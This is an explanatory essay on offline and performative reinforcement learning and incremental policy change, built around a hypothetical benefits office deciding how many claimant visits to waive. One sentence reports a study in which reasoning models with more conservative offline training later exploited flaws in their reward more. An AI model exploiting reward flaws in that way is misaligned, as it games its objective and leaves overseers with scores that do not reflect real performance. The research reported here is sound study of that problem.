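This penalty depends on an action's share of the records rather than on the number of records. A share of 2% could mean two approvals out of 100 or 2,000 out of 100,000, and with the same α the program would take the same step in both cases. Kumar and colleagues prove that a smaller α is enough when there are more records, so a designer with more records can lower it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes other methods that subtract a penalty for uncertainty directly. If that penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of records, the penalty for 2,000 approvals is about a thirtieth of the penalty for two.

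With a large enough α, CQL is very unlikely to overestimate the value of a policy as a whole, but this guarantee doesn't apply to individual actions. For example, an action that the new policy drops entirely gets an estimate slightly above its recorded average.

Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on records of simulated robots, with scores scaled so that random movement gets about 0 and an expert about 100. On records of a walking robot that mixed expert and random movement, CQL scored 91.1, the best earlier method 2.7 and plain imitation 0.7. On records of a hopping robot that contained only expert movement, CQL scored 109.9 and imitation 109.0. On one set of records of a robotic hand turning a pen, imitation scored 56.9 and CQL 40.3. CQL helped most when the records contained both good and bad behaviour, because the program then had different behaviours to choose between.

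### Copying the old policy where records are few

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes a method known as SPIBB. It counts how often each action appears in each situation in the past records. An action whose count falls below a threshold keeps exactly the probability it had under the old policy. All the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

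Suppose the office has handled 120 claims from students and sets the threshold at 10:

| | Approve at once | Phone first | Visit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of records | 6 | 42 | 72 |
| Old policy | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| New policy, if phoning has the best results | 5% | 95% | 0% |

The program keeps the share of immediate approvals unchanged, however good those six results look. It also nearly triples the share of phone calls in one step, because SPIBB does not limit the size of a change supported by enough records. If the office had only two possible actions and one fell below the threshold, neither action's share could change. A looser version lets the program use a rare action less often but never more often. This version lacks the formal guarantee, but it did better in most of the tests.

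The theory requires very high thresholds. An office might face two situations, a long queue and a short one, with two possible actions in each. If it earns at most one point a week and discounts future points by a factor of 0.9 a week, its discounted total is at most 10. Under the formula that Laroche and colleagues start from, the office would need about 517,000 records of each action in each situation to be 95% sure of losing no more than one of those 10 points. Their tests used thresholds such as 10 or 20, so the evidence for those values is experimental, as it is for practical trust regions.

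"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" (SPIBB) reports both the average and the worst 1% of results from 100,000 runs of each test. In a small grid world, ordinary learning improved on the old policy on average but sometimes failed disastrously, even with many records. The old policy had taken some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the records, which led to wrong estimates of their value. The looser version of SPIBB outperformed the old policy even in its worst 1% of runs. Another cautious method, which planned for the worst environment consistent with the records, produced a policy that stayed in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal.

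In a further set of randomly generated problems, the results depended heavily on how good the old policy was. Only SPIBB avoided serious losses in the worst runs when the old policy was good. When it was bad, ordinary learning was safer and did better on average, and SPIBB was too cautious unless it had many records. The incrementalist advice to stay close to existing practice is likewise most useful where that practice already works well.

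### Doubts about pessimism in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still extending these methods. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a program can estimate the old policy from the records if it is unknown, and *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) explores ways to use fewer records. But researchers have not agreed on which kind of pessimism to use, or how much.

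Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, found that no method did well on every set of records. Many developers had also tuned their programs by running them repeatedly in the target environment, without reporting how often. That undermines the results, because offline learning is meant for cases where such trials are too expensive or dangerous. If an office tuned α by watching how claimants fared, it would already be experimenting on them.

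Pessimism can also keep a poor practice in place. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two levers, one that pays out half the time and one that does not appear in the records. A sufficiently pessimistic program pulls the familiar lever forever. Ni and colleagues instead give the program a range of plausible guesses about the unfamiliar lever and let it try that lever briefly after deployment. If the unfamiliar lever pays out 20% of the time, ten trial pulls produce about three fewer wins. If it pays out 80% of the time, switching to it produces up to 30 more wins over 100 pulls.

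Across 33 sets of records, the method roughly matched the leading pessimistic methods and beat all previous results on seven. It did especially well where the recorded behaviour was poor. An office that followed this example would have to accept some bad outcomes for claimants during the trial.

How evenly pessimism is applied may matter more than how much is applied. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) studies problems in which some situations are equivalent. It proves that even extreme pessimism does not harm generalisation if it treats equivalent situations alike, while mild but uneven pessimism can do arbitrarily badly. If one of two similar districts has fewer records, a program that penalises waivers only in that district would treat claimants there differently for no good reason.

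Pessimism can also cause problems once a program starts learning from new experience. *ANCHOR* (2026) found in tests that CQL's penalty helped at first but later held back improvement beyond the old records. Removing those records from training could make performance collapse early on. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models with more conservative offline training later exploited flaws in their reward more. The damage increased with the degree of conservatism, but the comparison covers only three conditions, and chance alone would put three results in that order one time in six.

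### Chesterton's fence

The English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to remove it. Chesterton advised against letting him do so until he has found out why the fence is there. The blog post *Tradition and Change* compares CQL to this advice because CQL treats an untried action as dangerous until there is evidence that it works.

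Chesterton's principle and a pessimistic program both place the burden of proof on whoever wants the change, but the first requires knowing why a rule exists, while the second requires records of what happens without it. Suppose officers have always visited claimants in one district because paper forms used to go missing there, and everyone now applies online. Chesterton would let a reformer who learns this drop the rule. A pessimistic program would keep it, because the files contain no claims from that district handled without a visit. Now suppose officers are meant to phone every claimant's landlord but have skipped the call thousands of times, with good recorded results, and nobody remembers what the call was for. The program would drop the call, while Chesterton would want someone to find out its purpose first.

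Chesterton also presumed that a fence has a purpose, since somebody took the trouble to build it. Pessimism, however, protects any common practice, including habits that nobody chose.

*Tradition and Change* describes the fence as knowledge "derived from a historical reward function", meaning what people in the past were trying to achieve. CQL uses how often people took each action and scores the results by the current designer's reward, without inferring the historical one. If the fence keeps wolves out but the reward counts only travel time, the fence will look like a drawback in every record.

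Pessimism can replace Chesterton's inquiry when nobody can carry it out, but it is a poor reason to skip the inquiry when somebody could ask the officers.

### What the log leaves out

Records can mislead even when a practice is common and well documented. Suppose caseworkers handled 2,500 similar claims. They waived the visit for 500, and 2% of those payments were wrong. They visited the other 2,000 claimants, and 6% of those payments were wrong. The caseworkers waived visits for people they knew personally, but did not record this in the log.

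From the log, waiving visits looks safer and well supported. With 500 records, well above its threshold of 10 or 20, SPIBB would waive every visit. CQL would raise the share of waived visits only from 20% to 31%, assuming a correct payment is worth one point, a visit subtracts 0.1 and α is 0.1.

Suppose that payments to strangers go wrong 15% of the time without a visit, and payments to acquaintances go wrong 2% of the time with or without one. The program cannot tell the two groups apart, so it waives visits at random:

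| Who decides | Visits waived | Error rate predicted from the log | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 20% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Program copying the caseworkers' rate | 20% | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Program using CQL | 31% | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| Program using SPIBB | 100% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

Even a program that copies the old rate by waiving a random fifth of visits does harm, because it loses the caseworkers' skill in choosing which visits to waive. Its KL divergence from the old policy, measured from the log, would still be zero. SPIBB falls back on the old policy when its estimates are uncertain, but the office cannot keep following that policy once the decision passes to a program that lacks the caseworkers' information.

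More records of the same kind would only make the estimate more precise. With 500 waived visits, the office can be 95% sure that the error rate for such waivers is between about 1% and 4%. With 50,000, the range would narrow to between 1.9% and 2.1%, but this would still be the error rate only for acquaintances.

Statisticians call the acquaintance a hidden confounder, because it influenced both the decision and the result but is missing from the records. Standard tests of offline learning reveal little about this danger. In the environments Jackson and colleagues used, the program always has all the information relevant to what happens next.

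### How wrong the log could be

The office cannot find a hidden confounder by studying the log alone, but it can work out how much one might distort its estimate. Around 1990, the economist Charles Manski developed bounds that make no assumption about how people chose their actions. Of the 500 claims without a visit, 10 went wrong. Anywhere from none to all of the other 2,000 could have gone wrong without one, so if the office waived every visit, its error rate would be between 0.4% and 80.4%.

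That range is too wide to help with the decision. A sensitivity analysis narrows it by assuming a limit on how much the hidden factor influenced people's choices. The caseworkers made four visits for every one they waived. If they had no hidden knowledge, the same ratio would apply to claims that would go wrong without a visit. They waived the visit for 10 of those claims, so they would have visited another 40, and waiving every visit would produce 50 errors, or 2%.

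But perhaps they could sense trouble and visited such claimants more often. If they made 12 visits to them for every one they waived, three times the usual ratio, the 10 known errors would imply another 120. The possible results are:

| How much hidden knowledge raised the ratio of visits to waivers | Errors if the office waived every visit |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.0% |
| 2 times | 3.6% |
| 3 times | 5.2% |
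| 5 times | 8.4% |
| 7.5 times (the true figure in this example) | 12.4% |

The current error rate is 5.2%, so waiving every visit would reduce errors only if hidden knowledge raised the ratio less than threefold. The statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues used similar reasoning in 1959 to defend the finding that smoking causes lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so a hidden cause that fully explained the difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could suggest a plausible one.

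In 2018 Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou used sensitivity analysis to learn a policy. Their method assumes a limit on hidden influence and searches for the policy with the best guaranteed improvement over a baseline. If the office set the limit above three and cared only about errors, such a method would leave the decisions with the caseworkers.

The office cannot work out from the log what limit to choose, so somebody has to judge how much the caseworkers know that the files omit. Asking them would be a good start, since they could easily explain that they waive visits for people they know. The office could also look at caseworkers who had just moved to the area and knew nobody. Or it could waive visits for 100 claimants chosen at random, and expect about 12 errors rather than the two predicted from the log. Choosing at random would remove the link between acquaintance and waivers, which would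 remain in another 50,000 ordinary records.

### Skills that nobody can state

Acquaintance is easy to put into words, but much of what experienced people know is tacit. This is less of an obstacle to machine learning than it may seem, because a program can imitate a skill that nobody has explained. It can learn to recognise faces from labelled photographs, although the people who labelled them could not say how they recognised the faces. Polanyi thought that learning the theory of the motorcar could never replace a driver's skill. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, which defends markets against planning by AI, concedes that self-driving cars now perform very well.

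Imitation works in these cases because the photograph or the view of the road contains the cues people use. Whether people can state those cues is a separate matter. The caseworkers could have stated their cue in a sentence, but no program could learn it from a log that left it out. If the office had recordings of their phone calls, a program might learn to recognise acquaintances by how the two people greeted each other, even if nobody had labelled this.

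### Reading wishes from existing arrangements

The state of a place, like a record of decisions, can be evidence of what people know or want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a vase stands unbroken in a room where someone has been walking about, she has probably taken care to avoid it.

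The method simulates how the person would have acted under different possible preferences, then finds the preferences that make the present state most likely. Suppose a careless person would have a 10% chance of breaking a vase each day. The vase would survive 30 days only about 4% of the time, so finding it intact after a month is strong evidence that the person was careful. The robot then combines the inferred preferences with its instructions.

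In small simulated worlds, a robot using Shah and colleagues' method walked around the vase without being told to. It also saw apples in a basket near some trees, inferred that someone wanted them picked, and picked more. Relative reachability, which penalises a program for making future states harder to reach, protected the vase but left the apples on the trees. Their method can therefore recognise a change that people would welcome, which a penalty on side effects cannot do.

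This method is closer to Chesterton's advice than CQL is. A wooden fence rots unless somebody repairs it, so an old fence in good condition, unlike a fallen tree, is evidence that people wanted it there. But the method often doesn't infer why people wanted to keep something, so a reformer would still not know whether the fence was there to stop wolves that have since died out.

The method also misses wishes that people never had to act on. In one test the vase stood far from the person's known route, so its survival was no evidence that the person wanted it intact, and the robot broke it. Shah and colleagues add that people want oxygen in the air but did not put it there, so the method would not infer that wish. Their programs also had a hand-written list of features to consider and an exact model of how their world worked, and no government has such a model.

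The method has a further problem when applied to a society, whose arrangements may suit some people at the expense of others. The simulated rooms had one occupant, whose wishes had shaped everything in them. Someone who applied the same reasoning to the Tanzanian villages that Scott described could conclude that farmers wanted to live where officials had forced them to settle. Someone using the method could also mistake powerlessness for indifference. In the apple test, if the robot assumed that the person had spent a long time collecting only two apples, it concluded that she did not much want them. A long-standing backlog of claims could similarly look like evidence that claimants do not mind waiting.

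### Knowledge that may never reach the records

Some critics doubt that any records could be good enough. Cosmos Institute describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She responds to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and differences from their past meetings, but could not list these cues. Whoever decides what to record may leave them out. Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* gives the example of Sarah, who needs a car. To serve her as well as a market would, a planner would have to know that the local mechanic is her uncle and would give her a discount.

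The best reply is that these are gaps in particular records, and better records can fill many of them. A program can learn from video without a list of cues, just as a self-driving car can learn to drive without a theory of driving. Video helps less with cues that depend on years of shared history from before recording began. Recording can also suppress the information it is meant to capture, since a claimant may say less to an officer who is filming her. Still, how much records can capture depends partly on practical limits, which change as recording gets cheaper and models improve.

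Hayek had a more fundamental objection. He argued that competition creates much of the knowledge on which an economy depends, so some knowledge does not exist until people act. Cosmos Institute illustrates this with the Walkman, the portable cassette player that Sony launched in 1979. Sony's surveys had consistently found no demand for a player that could not record. People came to want one partly because it existed, so no earlier data could have revealed the demand.

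A defender of machine learning can answer that programs also learn by acting, as the program in Ni and colleagues' example does when it pulls the unfamiliar lever. Martinelli would reply that such a program only pursues a goal someone has given it, whereas entrepreneurs come up with new goals. But he is arguing against plans to replace markets altogether, and explicitly leaves aside narrower interventions such as price regulation. Hayek's point has a more modest consequence for a benefits office. The office can learn from its files about kinds of help it has already offered, but it may have to offer a new kind to find out whether anyone wants it.

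Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, goes further and argues that putting some knowledge into a formal record destroys it. Li accepts that AI can gradually absorb "operational" metis, such as an engineer's familiarity with how a particular computer system fails, but considers "constitutive" metis different. For example, an oncologist planning treatment with a patient's family has to judge whether a daughter who insists on aggressive treatment is expressing her father's wishes or her own grief. According to Li, such knowledge forms during the conversation, and the conversation changes what there is to know, whereas a harbour pilot's knowledge does not change the channels.

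One of Li's examples gives this claim little support. At some hospitals, oncologists rejected up to half of the treatment recommendations from IBM's Watson system. Li says this was because the system failed to account for patients' other illnesses, local drug supplies, cultural preferences and insurance. A fuller record could have contained most of these facts.

The best reply to Li is that anyone who takes part in a conversation can acquire the knowledge that arises in it, and a program can take part. Li shows that a file written beforehand cannot contain such knowledge, but not that only a human can acquire it. Li also says that a diagnosis signed by a physician is a different social act from an identical one produced by an algorithm. That may be a good reason to keep a physician in charge, but it concerns responsibility rather than knowledge, and it would apply even if the algorithm were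 always right.

Li's distinction is also hard to test. Li grants that AI can now largely do tasks such as simple tax preparation. Whenever a program becomes able to do another task, a defender of the theory can say that the metis involved was operational all along.

A weaker version of the claim still matters for the benefits office, because ending visits can hide errors from its records. During a visit, an officer might ask about a claimant's sister and learn that she has moved in with the claimant, which changes what the claimant should receive. The claimant may not have thought this relevant, or may have mentioned it only because she trusted the officer. If the office stops visiting her, the fact never enters the files, and the payment will look correct.

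## Observing how people respond before the next step

Even complete files would only describe how claimants behaved when the office visited 80% of them. If it visits fewer, some people will notice and take less care to report changes in their income, so patterns in the old records may not hold under the new rule. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised this objection, now known as the Lucas critique, to the forecasting models of his day. People take public policy into account when they make decisions, so when the policy changes, their decisions change too, and so do the statistical relationships that economists estimated from earlier decisions.

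The classic example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for inflation to be high when unemployment is low. Higher inflation can reduce unemployment for a while, but the gain fades once workers and firms expect the inflation and factor it into wages and prices. Some economists had taken the curve to mean that a government could keep unemployment lower by accepting permanently higher inflation.

Economists disagree about how much the Lucas critique matters. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) cites a 2005 study by Glenn Rudebusch, which found that the critique had only modest importance for models of monetary policy. It also cites Jesper Lindé, who argued in 2001 that a standard test cannot detect the problem in small samples. If Lindé is right, finding no response in a small sample is weak evidence that people did not respond.

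One remedy is to model what people want separately from the policy they face. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) argues that such a model can predict how people would behave under a new rule, whereas a model fitted only to past outcomes will be biased. But this requires modelling people's aims correctly, and incrementalists doubt that anyone can. The alternative is to change the policy slightly and observe how people respond.

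### Rewards that depend on the policy

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studied programs whose choice of policy changes the environment they learn from. A performative effect is a change in people's behaviour caused by the policy they face. It can alter the reward for an action, what is likely to happen next, or both.

Their smallest example has one situation and two actions, and it fits the benefits office if visits deter false claims. The more often the office visits, the more honest the claims become, so approvals without a visit turn out better. Visits then find fewer mistakes and earn less. If v is the share of claims the office visits, suppose that an approval without a visit earns 0.5 + 0.2v points and a visit earns 0.5 − 0.2v:

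| Share approved without a visit | Points per visit | Points per approval without a visit | Average over all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.404 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.500 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 90% | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.516 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |

Approvals without a visit have the better record until the share reaches 100%. An office that compares the two actions will therefore keep cutting visits even after 75%, when its average starts to fall.

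The guarantee for small steps depended on a formula that assumes a fixed environment. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derived a version for environments that respond. It averages the following sum over the situations and actions that the new policy would produce in the old environment:

advantage + (new reward − old reward) + γ × (effect of the changed chances of each next situation)

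The original formula contains only the advantage. In the example, an office that goes from 90% to 95% would predict a gain of 0.002 points per claim but lose 0.007. If it went only to 91%, it would predict a gain of 0.0004 but lose 0.0012.

In the original theorem, the penalty shrinks faster than the predicted gain as the step gets smaller, so the gain exceeds the penalty when the step is small enough. Basu and colleagues show that if people respond smoothly, the extra terms are at most proportional to the distance between the two policies. These terms may therefore shrink no faster than the predicted gain. If people's responses outweigh the gain from a large step, they may also outweigh the gain from every smaller step.

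### Stable policies and optimal ones

A performatively optimal policy performs best when each policy is judged in the environment it creates. In the example, the optimal policy is to approve 75% of claims without a visit. A performatively stable policy is one that nobody could improve on if the environment it created stayed the same. Approving 100% of claims without a visit is stable because visits and approvals then earn the same. Approving 75% is unstable because an analyst would see approvals earning 0.55 and visits 0.45, and would recommend ending visits.

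The usual way to look for a stable policy is to retrain repeatedly. Each round starts with adopting a policy and collecting new data after people have responded to it. The next policy is the one that would be best if the new environment stayed the same. An agency does much the same when it refits its fraud model every year on last year's cases.

The process doesn't always settle. Suppose that whenever the office changes its policy, people respond in a way that makes a further change half as large look best. If the first change is 10 points, the next ones are 5, 2.5 and so on, and the policy settles 20 points from where it began. If each change instead made a further change 20 percent larger look best, the changes would keep growing.

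Regularisation, a penalty that makes the chosen policy less sensitive to the data, can prevent this. Mandal and colleagues subtract λ/2 times the sum of the squared occupancies from the reward. This favours policies that spread their time over many situations and actions, rather than policies close to the current one. They prove that retraining converges if:

λ > 12 × S^1.5 × (2e + 5S × p) / (1 − γ)⁴

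S is the number of situations, while e and p measure how strongly the rewards and the chances of the next situation respond to a change in occupancy. With two situations, two actions, γ at 0.9, and e and p at only 0.01, λ would have to exceed about 40,700. The office could earn at most 10 points in total, but the penalty would be at least 500,000, so the reward would have almost no effect on the program's choices. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and retraining can settle with far less regularisation.

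Retraining may settle on a poor policy. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a world with 5 situations and 4 actions, in which the reward for an action equalled the probability that the policy would take it. The starting policy took each action a quarter of the time, so every action earned 0.25 and led to the same chances of each next situation. Because the data favoured no action and the regularisation favoured an even spread, the starting policy was already stable and retraining never changed it. A policy that always took the same action would have earned 1 each time.

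A public office could get stuck in the same way. If it has no staff to handle online claims, nobody will file one, and last year's data will show no need for such staff.

Chen and Huang's own method did find a better policy. It tries pairs of slightly different policies, measures how each performs in the environment it creates, and moves toward the one that did better. Incrementalist trial and correction is closer to this than to retraining, because it judges each step by what happens afterwards. An office that went from 75% to 80% would see its average fall from 0.525 to 0.524 and could reverse the change. But Chen and Huang's program evaluated about 800,000 policies. An office that waits months for each result can try only a few, and may be unable to tell 0.525 from 0.524.

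Basu and colleagues instead extend the usual learning method with estimates of how people respond. In simulations, their program earned more than retraining did, but it needs a model of how the environment changes with the policy. The guarantee is also loose, because with γ at 0.9 it allows a shortfall of about 10 points, the largest discounted total that an office earning at most one point a week could get.

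Most of these results assume that people respond smoothly. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops this assumption and lets the program choose at random among several policies. The program can then always reach a point where no small adjustment looks worthwhile, but Mandal gives an example where a larger change would still look better.

### Responses that take time

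People rarely adjust to a new policy all at once. Basu and colleagues give the example of a bank whose approval rate affects the average credit score of future applicants. In each round, the average moves part of the way towards a new level. If it moves halfway each time, half the adjustment remains after one round and a quarter after two.

Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, derived how long a program should wait before retraining in such cases. Their formula also takes account of the size of the shift and the accuracy required, but the main factor is how much of the adjustment remains after each round. If the office wants people to have completed 95% of their adjustment, it should wait:

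| Adjustment remaining after each quarter | Quarters to wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 70% | 9 |
| 90% | 29 |

Waiting slows the program down, especially if it throws away the data it gathers in the meantime. Rank and colleagues' method keeps these data but gives more weight to recent rounds. In one version, the program takes 30% of its data from the oldest of three rounds and 33% from the middle one, so the latest round has to supply only 37%.

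A test of this method used a grid world where one program proposed moves and another gradually changed how it overrode them. With λ at only 0.1, the method settled faster than ordinary retraining, although it updated its policy a third as often. Pooling old and new data works best when the environment changes slowly, because the older data are still nearly right. If claimants adapted within a month, data from last year would mostly mislead the office.

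The theory assumes that people start to respond straight away and that the response then tapers off, so a few quiet quarters mean that the adjustment is nearly over. If the response starts late, the same quiet quarters may mean that it has not begun.

### A loss that starts a year later

Suppose the office takes a step at the start of each quarter. Each step immediately saves 100,000 a year in visiting costs. It also leads to wrong payments that cost 150,000 a year, but these begin twelve months later, when claimants' circumstances have changed and no officer has visited to find out.

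After four steps, the office is saving 400,000 a year and has had no losses yet, but those steps will cause losses of 600,000 a year. The table shows what happens next, in thousands per quarter, assuming that losses also take twelve months to stop after a reversal.

| Quarter | Savings from the four steps | Losses from the four steps | Result if the office keeps them | Result if it reverses them after quarter 5 |
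|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | +25 | +25 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | +50 | +50 |
| 3 | 75 | 0 | +75 | +75 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | +100 | +100 |
| 5 | 100 | 37.5 | +62.5 | +62.5 |
| 6 | 100 | 75 | +25 | −75 |
| 7 | 100 | 112.5 | −12.5 | −112.5 |
| 8 | 100 | 150 | −50 | −150 |
| 9 | 100 | 150 | −50 | −150 |
| 10 onwards | 100 | 150 | −50 | 0 |

The reform still looks profitable in quarter 6. If the office kept taking a step every quarter and watched only its overall result, it would not see a quarterly loss until quarter 13. By then it would have committed itself to losing 650,000 a year.

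Reversing the steps makes the results worse for a year, because the savings stop at once while the losses continue. A new manager could easily conclude that reversing them was the mistake. By the end of quarter 9, the office is 400,000 worse off than if it had kept the steps, and it needs two more years to catch up.

The office took four small steps before it had any evidence of their delayed effects. For learning about those effects, this was equivalent to taking one step four times as large. A limit on each step therefore protects the office only if the office also limits the total change it makes within the longest plausible delay.

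Waiting also delays savings if the steps turn out to be harmless. If the office had taken one step, waited until the end of quarter 5 and then reversed it, it would have lost 62,500 in total instead of 175,000. But if the steps had been harmless, one step would have saved only 125,000 over those five quarters, compared with 350,000 for four. On these figures, waiting has the better expected result only if the chance of harm is above two-thirds. The case for waiting is stronger if the office might overlook the first losses, if it would struggle to reverse the steps, or if the harm is irreversible.

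### Steps too small to learn from

Some economists use the Lucas critique to argue for small changes. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest Policy Interventions*, call an intervention modest if it doesn't significantly change what people believe about how the government sets policy. They measure this by comparing its effects with normal historical variation. They found that many changes the US Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest, so a model fitted to past data can forecast their effects reliably. Such changes can still have substantial effects on the economy.

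Harrison (2014), in *Estimating the effects of forward guidance in rational expectations models*, restricts simulated interventions to those unlikely to make people revise their beliefs, which amounts to a trust region based on what people would notice. A long series of changes can exceed such a limit even if each one is small. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, calculated interest rates for the United States from 2006 under the assumption that each change would take people by surprise. The resulting rates required large surprises several quarters in a row, which they concede makes the assumption less credible.

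If people don't notice a step, the old predictions stay valid, but policymakers can't learn from it how people will respond once they do notice. The benefits office could cut visits one point at a time and see no response until claimants realised that visits had become rare.

Small steps reveal some effects better than others. Suppose 5% of payments are wrong after a visit and 10% are wrong without one. If the office randomly chose which extra claims to approve without a visit, it would need about 430 of them, and as many visited claims, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100,000 claims a year, raising the share approved without a visit by one percentage point would supply enough claims in about five months.

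The response of claimants in general is much harder to detect, because it is spread thinly over everybody. Suppose that each 10-point step makes people a little less careful and raises the share of wrong payments by half a point across all claims, from 5% to 5.5%. The office could look for this by taking the step in half its districts and comparing the two halves:

| Size of step | Rise in wrong payments | Claims needed in each half | Time needed |
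|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.5 points | 31,000 | 8 months |
| 5 points | 0.25 points | 122,000 | 2.4 years |
| 1 point | 0.05 points | 3 million | 60 years |

Halving the step roughly quadruples the number of claims needed. These figures are optimistic because they leave out other differences between districts. Mandal proves a similar limit for learning programs. In one problem, the program chooses among 20 actions, one of which gives a lower reward once the program relies on it. If the response has a strength of 0.1, no method can reliably find a nearly stable policy from fewer than 83 trials. At a strength of 0.01, the limit rises to about 8,300.

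A step whose effect is too small to detect does little harm, but the harm from twenty such steps can add up without anyone finding evidence against any of them.

The office can get a clearer answer by making a larger change in fewer places. A 10-point step in a twentieth of the districts adds 500 approvals without a visit each year, the same as a one-point step in half the districts, but the office could detect the response in about 3.4 years instead of 60. This fits Popper's idea of a confined experiment better than the advice to keep every change small. However, each claimant in the test districts faces a bigger change, so the office needs to be ready to help those harmed by the change.

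### When to continue, pause or reverse

Scott told planners to stand back and observe after each step but didn't say for how long. A reasonable wait is the longest plausible delay before an effect begins, plus the time needed to collect enough cases to detect it. If harm could take 12 months to appear and the office then needs 8 months of claims, it should wait 20 months before extending a 10-point step. An office that can't wait that long could still go ahead, but it would be relying on its old forecast rather than the results of the trial.

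The right comparison group depends on how people respond. A lottery among claimants reveals the direct effect of skipping a visit, but winners and losers have heard the same rumours about how often officers visit. To measure the response to those rumours, the office has to compare whole districts and keep some on the old policy for long enough. It should also announce the change in the test districts if it plans to announce it everywhere later. Kitagawa and Martinalli treat surprise and announced changes as separate problems because an announcement changes what people expect. People may also respond less to a trial they know will end soon.

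The office should look for delayed harm before it shows up in the accounts. It could visit a random 2% of the claimants it had approved without a visit, perhaps six months after approval. At 30,000 such approvals a year, that would mean 600 visits. A visit could reveal that a claimant's sister had moved in, which the ordinary files would not show. Appeals, repeat phone calls and resignations among experienced officers might also give early warning.

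Statistical tests can help show when a relationship has shifted. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) describes tests for abrupt changes at particular dates. These tests suit a sudden response better than a gradual one, so the office would also need to track the trend.

The benefits office may learn too little from a policy chosen only for its expected results. Kitagawa and Martinalli point out that a government that sets policy repeatedly has a reason to experiment, because today's choice affects what it will know tomorrow. Neither a plan fixed in advance nor a fresh calculation each period takes this into account. The office might therefore choose a 10-point trial in a few districts over a safer one-point step everywhere, even if it expects slightly worse results at first.

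Finally, the office should decide in advance what would make it stop, counting the losses its past steps are still going to cause as well as those it has seen. In the example, the first step's losses appear in quarter 5, at 37,500 a quarter. If the other three steps behave the same way, losses will reach 150,000 a quarter, against savings of 100,000. That is enough reason to take no more steps and to check quickly whether the loss is real. If it is, the office should warn its funders that results will get worse for a year, then reverse the steps.

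## Setting the goal and hearing objections

The office can count only the losses it looks for, which in the example of delayed harm were wrong payments. A claimant who gave up because nobody helped her with the form would not appear in those figures, so the office could run its trial perfectly and never learn about her. Lindblom expected somebody to object on behalf of people like her. A program that maximises a reward will take account of them only if a designer thought of them beforehand or somebody changes the reward later.

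### Agreement without a common goal

Lindblom's administrator decides what he values by choosing between specific measures, so he has no earlier list of goals to judge his choice against. He can only ask whether people agree on the measure itself. Lindblom thought they often could, even when their goals conflicted. In his example, liberals in the US Congress supported extending old-age insurance to strengthen federal welfare programmes, while conservatives supported it to reduce union demands for private pensions. Labour mediators similarly reported that the two sides in a dispute could accept a specific proposal even when they couldn't agree on a general rule for settling disputes.

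An official who considers only a few goals will overlook others. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, Lindblom argued that every important interest has a watchdog, such as an agency or a pressure group, that will object to measures that threaten that interest. He called this process partisan mutual adjustment. Wikisum's *Lindblom the Intelligence of Democracy*, a summary of his 1965 book, defines it as coordination without a central manager, a dominant common purpose or rules that fully settle how the parties deal with one another. Pedestrians coordinate this way when they pass each other on a pavement.

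Lindblom claimed that this process does more than prevent abuses of power. Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* explains that he thought many independent groups would produce more rational and balanced policies than a central authority would.

Suppose the office proposes approving 30% of claims without a visit. The finance ministry welcomes the savings, but a charity objects that some people get help with their forms only when an officer visits. After some argument, the office adopts the 30% target but lets any claimant ask for a visit. Nobody has had to decide how many points that help is worth, and the final measure was not among the office's original options.

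### A small step towards the wrong goal

Suppose a program makes the decision, using a reward fixed in advance. The reward is 0.1 points higher for an approval without a visit than for a visit. In a fuller account, it would be 0.05 points lower than for a visit, because some claimants lose help with their forms. Increasing the share of claims approved without a visit from 20% to 30% raises the average score by 0.01 points per claim and makes the true result 0.005 points worse. After seven more such steps, the share is 100%, the score has risen by 0.08 points in total, and the true result has fallen by 0.04.

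The office could check the score carefully after every step, and each time the step would appear to have worked. Small steps would still help, because the charity would have eight chances to object instead of one. But the office would need some way to hear those objections, since they will never show up in the score.

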